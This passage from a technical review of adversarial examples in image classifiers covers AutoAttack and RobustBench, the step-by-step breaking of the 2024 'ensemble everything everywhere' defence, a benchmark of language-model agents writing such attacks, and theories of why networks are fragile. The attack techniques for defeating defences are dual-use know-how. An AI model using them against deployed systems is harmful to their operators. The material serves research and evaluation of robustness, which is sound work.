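$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_y$ is the logit for the correct label and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 9, 4 and −1 and the first label is correct, the loss is $-5/10 = -0.5$. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss becomes $-500/1000$, which is the same. Inflating the logits no longer hides anything.

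Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, not a definitive one.

Later that year, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with fixed budgets such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure. The software also flags its own results when they look unreliable. An additional attack lowered the accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries at the time by less than 0.1 points, which suggests that AutoAttack measures the robustness of that kind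 of model well.

AutoAttack measures the robustness of models on RobustBench well partly because RobustBench excludes the kinds of model that AutoAttack handles badly. These are models whose gradient is zero nearly everywhere, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argued that such designs usually make attacks harder without making the model more robust, and that no standard test could yet assess them reliably. They acknowledged a possible bias, since the rules would also exclude a defence of this kind that worked.

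Because the test is fixed, designers can also, deliberately or not, produce models that resist AutoAttack in particular, so the organisers ask outsiders for adaptive attacks. RobustBench covers only the threats it defines, mostly small perturbations under two norms. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026. *VanillaBench* criticises it for listing only robust models, so that readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy those models lose.

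### A promising defence from 2024

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which seemed to avoid the old mistakes. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, passes them through one network, and collects a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions, which is meant to stop any single layer from determining the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training.

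Those figures deserved to be taken seriously partly because they came from AutoAttack. Another test also suggested that the gradients were meaningful. When an attack with no limit on the size of its changes pushed a blank image towards "cat", cat-like features appeared, as researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code. AutoAttack left their CIFAR-10 version with 61.8% accuracy. Then they attacked it step by step:

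- Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%.
- Attacking a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple average, and transferring the results, reduced it to 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices reduced it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

Using the best attack on each image from this method and a similar one reduced CrossMax's accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. CrossMax had been masking the gradient, and every technique used to show this was several years old. The defence is also randomised, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it.

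Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple check would have caught the problem. They modified the network so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation code on it. The code found one only 60% of the time.

The attackers also made an error. An earlier version of their report contained perturbations ten times larger than the rules allowed, because their program ran several attacks in a row and measured the size limit for each from the previous result instead of from the original image. Fort found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the defence and the size limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, apart from adversarial training, empirical defences of this type had so far ended up "broken without exception".

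### Can AI agents do the testing?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed program such as AutoAttack. It applies less clearly to a language model that can read a paper and its code, guess what is blocking the gradient, and write a new attack.

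*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can write attacks that break published defences for image classifiers without help. Unlike many benchmarks, it tests real research work instead of artificial exercises, so an agent that solved it could produce research-quality results. The paper described the task as hard but "not intractable" for the models of early 2025, partly because these defences are usually easier to break than traditional security systems. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that assessment is probably too cautious now.

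Successful attacks are easy to check, because a short program can confirm that an image is within the perturbation limit and that the defended model misclassifies it. The bug in the 2024 attack is a good reason to run the same check on an agent's results. An agent's failure to break a defence is as hard to interpret as a human evaluator's.

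## Are networks fooled because they behave too linearly?

Breaking a defence proves that a network still has adversarial examples, but does not explain why. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that rare pockets of error lie close to almost every image, which would require a very irregular, non-linear network. A year later, in the paper that introduced the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail for nearly the opposite reason, because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

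### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, as in the one-step attack. If the weights have an average size of $m$, ignoring their signs, the score shifts by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon\,|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

An MNIST digit has $n = 784$ pixels. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing each pixel shifts the score by only 0.005 on average, but the changes together shift it by 3.92. If the score for a wrong label starts at −2 and the classifier turns a score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, the probability of the wrong label rises from 12% to 87%.

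Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n} = 0.14$. This fits the 2013 experiments, in which random noise did little damage.

The effect grows with the size of the image. With the same weights and 150,528 input values, the shift is about 753. An attacker could get a shift of 3.92 by changing each value by only 0.0005, about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A linear classifier with these weights must react to changes that small, even though they should not affect how an image is classified.

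Engineers build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from parts that are nearly linear. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Older sigmoid units flatten out at both ends of their range, so engineers tune them to stay in the nearly linear middle, where training works best. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity makes networks easy to fool as well as easy to train.

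### The evidence from 2014

Their one-step attack calculates the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the network. It made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The perturbation was fairly large, at a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. Still, a single straight step should often have missed if the network curved sharply around each image.

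Goodfellow and colleagues also took an MNIST image of a 4, added more and more of the same adversarial perturbation, well past the first error, and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range rather than appearing in small, scattered pockets. The plot covers only one digit and one direction, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

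If adversarial examples came from accidental quirks in individual networks, averaging several networks should cancel out those quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The combined networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one.

For comparison, they tested a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. Each unit stores a pattern $\mu$ and responds according to how close the input is to it, for example with $\exp(-\beta\|x-\mu\|^2)$. This response falls toward zero as the input moves away from the pattern. In a linear model, the score keeps growing as an attacker pushes the input further along the weights, so the model becomes more confident.

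The attack made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Confidence can fall that low because the network scores each of the ten digits separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. On images of random noise, an ordinary network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit 98% of the time, while the RBF network never did.

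Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune", but that overstates their resistance, since the model got more than half of the digits wrong. Low confidence helps only if the system can decline to answer. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and when the researchers built deeper models with similar units, every one that resisted the attack failed to learn its training images well.

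Goodfellow and colleagues' last piece of evidence concerned transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Under the linear account, this should happen whenever the perturbation points roughly along the second network's gradient. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier and so have similar gradients. To test this, they gave a linear softmax model adversarial digits made for a deep maxout network.

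When both models were wrong, the softmax model chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. If mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, two models would agree about 11% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases and with the softmax model in 53.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. But some digits may be easier to mistake for each other, whatever the model. In that case, the fair baseline is well above 11%, and linearity would mainly explain the difference between 54% and 85%.

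### Objections from linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin, of University College London, made the best-known criticism of the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They pointed out that the original image's score is also a sum over $n$ inputs. If that score grows as fast as the shift caused by the perturbation, the attacker gains nothing from a larger image.

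They tested this on a linear support vector machine that told 3s from 7s, using digits of 28 by 28 pixels and the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 at both sizes, so the perturbations were just as visible in the enlarged images, even though those had 51 times as many inputs.

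Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the model ignored the left half and gave almost equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker can therefore reach the decision boundary only by turning the right half grey.

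The formula from 2014 gives the same answer. With a weight of $m$ on each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, the two classes' scores differ by $5{,}000m$, so the boundary is $2{,}500m$ from each. A change of $\epsilon$ per pixel shifts the score by $5{,}000\,\epsilon m$, so $\epsilon$ must be 0.5, half the full range from black to white, to reach the boundary. This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it is not fragile.

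They also argued that the linear classifiers' failures on MNIST differ in kind from those of deep networks. The perturbations that fool the linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise. Explaining the simple model's mistakes therefore does not explain those of a far more accurate network.

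### Does the original score keep up?

Whether the score grows as fast as the shift depends on what the extra inputs contain. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. If the weights repeat in the same way, a score of 10 becomes about 510 on the 200-by-200 image, and a shift of 3.92 becomes about 200. The ratio of score to shift stays the same, so Tanay and Griffin are right about this case.

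Now suppose that the weights and pixels are independent, with each weight as likely to be positive as negative. The terms of the score then partly cancel, like the effects of random noise, and the score grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker's shift still grows like $n$, because the attacker chooses every sign. With weights of size 0.05, pixel values of typical size 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Inputs | Typical original score | Attacker's shift | Ratio |
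|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.7 | 3.92 | 5.6 |
| 150,528 | 9.7 | 753 | 78 |

A trained classifier falls somewhere between these cases. Its weights must match the pixels to some extent for it to work, but they need not match them everywhere. The objection therefore refutes the claim that high dimension is enough by itself, but dimension may still matter.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the 2014 argument in another way. Engineers start training from random weights, which they make smaller when a unit has more inputs so that its output stays about the same size. Typical weights shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$ while the score stays about the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds for a wide range of network designs before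 training begins.

To check whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size, but networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, and the total size of their input gradient increased in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

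Enlarging the images made deep networks more fragile but did not affect the fragility of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier. This is probably because the linear classifier learned smooth weights, which looked much the same at both sizes, while the deep networks kept some of the randomness they started with. The effect of image size also weakened, and eventually disappeared, when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on strong enough attacks, so having many inputs does not inevitably make a network more fragile.

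### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offered their own explanation, which they called boundary tilting. Natural images fill only a thin region, known as the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. A classifier needs to separate the classes inside that region, and ordinary training does little to determine the angle at which its decision boundary continues outside it. If the boundary leans along a direction in which natural images hardly vary, it can pass very close to all of them while the classifier still labels them correctly.

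Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose every image has two coordinates. The first is between 0.8 and 1.2 for dogs and between −1.2 and −0.8 for cats. The second is between −0.01 and 0.01 for both, so it carries no information about the animal. Compare two linear classifiers that answer "dog" when the score is positive:

- The upright classifier computes $s = x_1$. A typical dog at $(1, 0)$ is a distance of 1 from the boundary.
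- The tilted classifier computes $s = x_1 + 50x_2$. The second term is never more than 0.5 in size for a real image, so every dog still scores at least 0.3 and every cat at most −0.3.

Both classifiers are right about every real image. But the typical dog is only $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 50^2} \approx 0.02$ from the tilted boundary, one-fiftieth of its distance from the other classifier's boundary. The shortest path to the tilted boundary changes the first coordinate by only 0.0004 and moves the second to −0.02, twice as far from zero as it ever is in a real image. The altered image has then reached the boundary, although it is still a dog by the coordinate that matters.

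Tanay and Griffin worked out how little accuracy a tilt need cost. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in both directions, and let $r$ be the standard deviation in the thin direction divided by that in the main one. Tilting the boundary from an angle $\theta_1$ to an angle $\theta_2$ changes the labels of this share of inputs:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big].$$

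With $r = 0.001$, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees relabels just 0.2% of them.

To see why training would tilt a boundary, they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every training image, the weights hardly changed. Without it, the classifier separated all the training images, including the pure noise, by exploiting tiny accidental differences. Its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle, and faint, noise-like perturbations could now fool it. These looked much more like the perturbations that fool deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

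Tanay and Griffin suggested that the decision boundaries of deep networks tilt in a similar way because the networks overfit, but they did not test this. Overfitting does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different images should overfit to different accidental patterns. They may share the directions in which images vary little, but it is not obvious why their boundaries would tilt the same way along them.

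Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) reported some evidence for tilting in deep networks in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They trained a model to compress and rebuild images, and used the difference between an image and its rebuilt version as a rough measure of its distance from the data manifold. On three datasets, adversarial examples for ordinary networks lay further from the manifold than those for networks trained on attacks. This would be expected if ordinary training tilts the boundary, since the shortest route to a tilted boundary leaves the manifold. They saw the tilt itself only in a two-dimensional example, where ordinary training tilted a small network's boundary and training on attacks straightened it. They called the link to full-sized networks a conjecture.

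### Should networks be less linear, or more?

If networks are fragile because they are too linear, making them less linear should help. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) described networks whose units operate mostly on the flat ends of their response curves, and reported that these networks resisted both one-step and iterative attacks. A month later, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) traced the resistance to numerical limits in calculating the gradients, and showed that the attacks succeeded after a simple correction.

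According to Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) in *Adversarial Examples*, thermometer encoding grew out of the same idea. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke this defence, among others. These failures do not refute the linear account, because both methods mostly hid the gradient, but nobody had shown that non-linearity helps.

#### Counting linear pieces

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a single linear function in each. The function changes wherever a unit switches between zero and a positive output. They wrote an algorithm that finds every such point on the line between two images. They found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of a one-step attack crosses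 more regions than moving in a random direction. They concluded that this disproved the core assumption of the linear explanation.

Counts of linear regions disproved the most literal version of the linearity explanation, in which the network computes exactly the same linear function for both the original and the adversarial image. They are weak evidence against the approximate version, because the line between the two images can cross many regions where the network has nearly equal slopes, and the network is then almost linear along that line.

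#### Measuring the curve

Comparing one-step attacks with many-step attacks is a better test of linearity, because recalculating the gradient would gain the attacker little if the network were close to linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, using CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 4/255. An ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy against one step but only 0.2% against 20 steps. After some further training on adversarial examples, the network was more robust and behaved almost linearly, with 61.0% accuracy against one step and 56.9% against 20.

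They explained this through curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the image changes. Along a single direction, moving a distance $r$ raises the loss by about

$$g r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2,$$

where $g$ is the slope at the original image and $\nu$ is the curvature. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by 1, and $g = 1$. With no curvature, the attacker must move a distance of 1. If $\nu = 4$, a distance of 0.5 is enough, and if $\nu = 24$, 0.25 is enough. For a given slope, then, a loss that curves upwards is easier to attack.

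To check that low curvature causes robustness and does not merely accompany it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away in the attack direction, and penalises the difference. These are the results for a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

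| Training | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, WideResNet | Robust accuracy, ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Reducing curvature gave most of the benefit of training on adversarial examples. It lowered clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training did on the smaller network, and more on the larger one. An attack that needs no gradients left the larger network with 44.5% accuracy, no lower than the gradient attack did, so gradient masking does not explain the result.

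Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple inequality:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma.$$

The first term on the right is the change in the loss that the gradient predicts. The second, $\gamma$, is the largest error in this straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget. An attacker can therefore succeed only if the gradient is large or the loss curves. Qin and colleagues trained networks to keep both terms small. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the networks reached 47% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for their own version of training on attacks, and training took a fifth of the time.

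They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks with different numbers of steps. When the training attacks had only one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was about a hundredth of that and accuracy under attack was about 46%. The networks trained on weak attacks had learned a jagged loss that defeated those attacks but not stronger ones.

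*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found the same pattern on 10,000 ImageNet images. The loss of two robust models departed from a straight line by about a hundredth as much as an ordinary model's did, and the more robust of the two had the straighter loss.

#### A linear score with a curved loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their result as contradicting the claim that networks are too linear. The result contradicts that claim less than it seems to, because the 2014 argument was about the network's scores and the later studies measured its loss, which can be nonlinear even when the scores are perfectly linear.

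If a two-class model has a linear score of 5 in favour of the right answer, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.007, and the loss curve is almost flat there. If a perturbation then lowers the score by 7, to −2, a straight-line extrapolation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.05, but it actually rises by 2.1. The loss bends sharply because the linear score moved so far. A penalty on the bending therefore also discourages scores that small perturbations can move a long way.

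Qin and colleagues proved a version of this. For the usual cross-entropy loss, when the model gives the correct label a high probability, a small $\gamma$ implies a small slope, apart from an error in their approximation. In one experiment they penalised only $\gamma$, and the network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack. Making the loss "more linear" in this sense largely means making the network's answer more constant around each image, which Goodfellow and colleagues would also have wanted.

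Comparing one step with 20 avoids this ambiguity, because one step is the best possible attack on a two-class model with a linear score, no matter how much the loss curves. The drop from 38.0% to 0.2% is therefore good evidence that the scores of ordinary deep networks are far from linear, even within 4/255.

### What remains of the linear account

The part of the 2014 argument that has held up best is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one when each has the right sign. This requires neither strange pockets nor extreme non-linearity. For very small perturbations, the gradient also predicts how much damage an attack will do. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks by different methods, then attacked them by changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, just over 1/255. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless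 of training method. Penalising large gradients also protected the networks about as well as training them on PGD attacks.

At 4/255, by contrast, an attacker who follows the curve does far better than one who takes a single straight step. The linear account is a good approximation close to an image and an increasingly poor one further away. The half-noise images show that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough to cause adversarial examples, and that the weights must also respond to changes that do not matter.

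It is less clear why training leaves such weights in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) found that no explanation of adversarial examples had been fully accepted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggested that away from the training images, gradients tend to return to what they were like when the network's weights were random. This could explain why the gradients are large, but random weights would point different networks' gradients in unrelated directions. Adversarial examples transfer between networks only if these directions are partly shared, so something the networks have in common, such as the data, must also shape the gradients.

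## Does the geometry of high-dimensional data make the errors unavoidable?

In 2014, a member of Cosma Shalizi's reading group wondered whether every classifier with thousands of inputs would have decision boundaries close to most images. If so, no training method could remove adversarial examples, however linear or non-linear the network. In 2018, several research groups took up the idea and used concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, to prove theorems about every possible classifier.

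### Concentration of measure

A random point on the surface of a globe of radius 1 is equally likely to be at any height from −1 to 1, measured from the equator, so 10% of points have a height between −0.1 and 0.1. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, and about 97% of points lie within 0.1 of the equator.

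If the northern half of the sphere is painted red, about 99% of all points in 500 dimensions are either red or within 0.1 of a red point, compared with 55% on an ordinary globe. Breaking the red half into scattered patches would bring even more points close to it. Mathematicians have proved that the half sphere has the fewest points nearby of all the sets that cover half a sphere. The general form of this effect is called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that contains at least half of the probability.

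*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) used this to show that almost every point is close to an error, even when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. The points far from every error cannot make up half of the sphere, because then nearly every point, including some of the errors, would be close to them. So at least half of the sphere is close to an error, and nearly every other point is close to that half. In 500 dimensions, each of these two steps covers a distance of about 0.1. On an ordinary globe, if the errors formed a cap around the north pole, its edge would be about 1.4 from the equator.

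Their theorem covers any space with this property, including bell-curve distributions and long lists of independent yes-or-no features. In a list of $n$ such features, the number an attacker needs to change grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as many features, the attacker changes about 10 times as many, so the share of features changed falls to about a tenth of what it was. The theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some errors, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated in this way.

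### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect in trained networks by inventing a task whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to decide which sphere the point is on. A perfect classifier could just check whether the point's distance from the centre is more or less than 1.15.

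They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, where it made no errors. They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that pulled the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so the correct answer could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

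The outer sphere is only 0.3 away in a straight line, which makes the distance of 0.18 less striking. It is more surprising that the errors lie on the inner sphere itself, since the network had trained on millions of such points. Boundary tilting cannot account for these errors, because it explains adversarial examples by what happens outside the data manifold. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, although there may have been some it missed.

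#### How far away can the nearest error be?

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{error rate})}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left. With $n = 500$, the bottom of the fraction is 22.4. An error rate of 1% gives $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$, and an error rate of one in ten million gives $5.20/22.4 \approx 0.23$. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

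These figures are for the best possible arrangement, with all the errors in one cap. Even then, the cap extends almost to the equator, where most of the points are, and scattered errors would be even closer to those points.

The researchers compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit, even for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. On this task, a network's errors could therefore be much further away only if it made fewer of them.

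#### A network with no adversarial examples

One of the three designs could avoid errors altogether. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right about every point on both spheres if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 values ended up in this range, so it had no adversarial examples. When they limited the training set to a million points, more than 300 of the values fell outside the range. The network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples existed.

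A hypothetical example shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Suppose half of the $\alpha_i$ are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so every one of them is wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is then about 0.8, which is below 1, so the network classifies the point correctly. The sum exceeds 1 only if more than 83% of the squared length is in the second group, which practically never happens for a random point. But an attacker can push the sum above 1 by moving a typical point about 0.36 along the sphere.

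Ordinary training does not necessarily correct such values. In another experiment, the squaring network started from a perfect solution and continued to train. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again. Training minimises the average loss, which hardly depends on errors this rare.

### Theorems about images

Real images do not lie on a sphere. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they lie in a cube with one dimension for each value. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for this cube that covers even classifiers with perfect accuracy. It makes three assumptions:

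- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label.
- The label of the class in question covers at most half of the cube.
- The density of that class never exceeds some number $U$. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, $U$ would be 1, and the more tightly its images cluster, the larger $U$ becomes.

Now pick a random image from the class. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or a point with a different label lies within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$. The probability of this is at least

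$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The published statement has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a misprint that a later paper corrected. With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is over 99%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it determines how visible the change is. An L2 distance of 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than 5/255 in CIFAR-10 and by less than 1/255 in a 150,528-dimensional ImageNet image.

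The theorem's guarantee is weak when $U$ is large. A class with $U = 1$ consists of pure static, in which every pixel value is random. If a class is instead spread evenly over a box that covers half the range of each value, then on images the size of CIFAR-10's the box takes up $1/2^{3072}$ of the cube, and $U$ is about $10^{925}$. The formula then guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 26, which is enough to turn almost any picture plain grey. The theorem is also weak for the L-infinity norm, where the formula gives a negative number at a budget of 8/255 even when $U = 1$.

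Shafahi and colleagues discussed ways around their own result. A classifier could answer "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker could still push images into that region. If images lie on a thin manifold, their density has no upper limit and the theorem does not apply directly. Adding a little random noise to each image would thicken the manifold and make the upper limit, $U$, finite, although it could still be enormous. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

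#### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images arise. They supposed that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image, and that changing the numbers by some distance changes the image by at most $L$ times that distance. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images that a perturbation of length $\eta$ can push to another label is at least

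$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

A perturbation of length $2L$ is therefore enough for about 83% of images. If images are scaled so that their average length matches that of their lists of random numbers, an image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, the perturbation is 20% of the image's length when $d = 100$, but only 2% when $d = 10{,}000$.

The same reasoning applies to transfer. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, then for most images a single perturbation within the same limit changes both of their labels. This may help explain why different networks share weaknesses, since the result depends only on the data, not on how the networks are built. However, the theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists, and an attack on one network may find a different one.

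Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with $d = 100$. By their estimate, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. The two networks they tested were much more fragile than the theorem required. A change of about 0.02% fooled an ordinary network on a quarter of the images, and a change of 0.2% did the same to a network trained on attacks.

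The theorem applies to any classifier, including human vision. If people do resist small perturbations, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, and the average digit was 6.59 from the nearest error. A real convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. Errors can therefore lie far out along one of those few directions, so a small error rate on MNIST does not force errors to be close to most images.

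### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its images in a tiny part of the space, with a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. An image is safe only if it is more than $\epsilon$ inside the region with its label, and in high dimensions very little of a region is that far inside. For example, removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves 97% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions. The safe images must all fit into the volume that remains.

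Even if each class occupies a tiny volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore also proved that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely in its own region and the regions are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within $\epsilon$ of that class's region.

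They illustrated this with two classes on a sphere. One lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density rises without limit toward that point. The other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The inevitability theorem guarantees nothing here, and a flat cut between the two classes works well. In 500 dimensions, a perturbation of 0.01 can move only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second across the cut.

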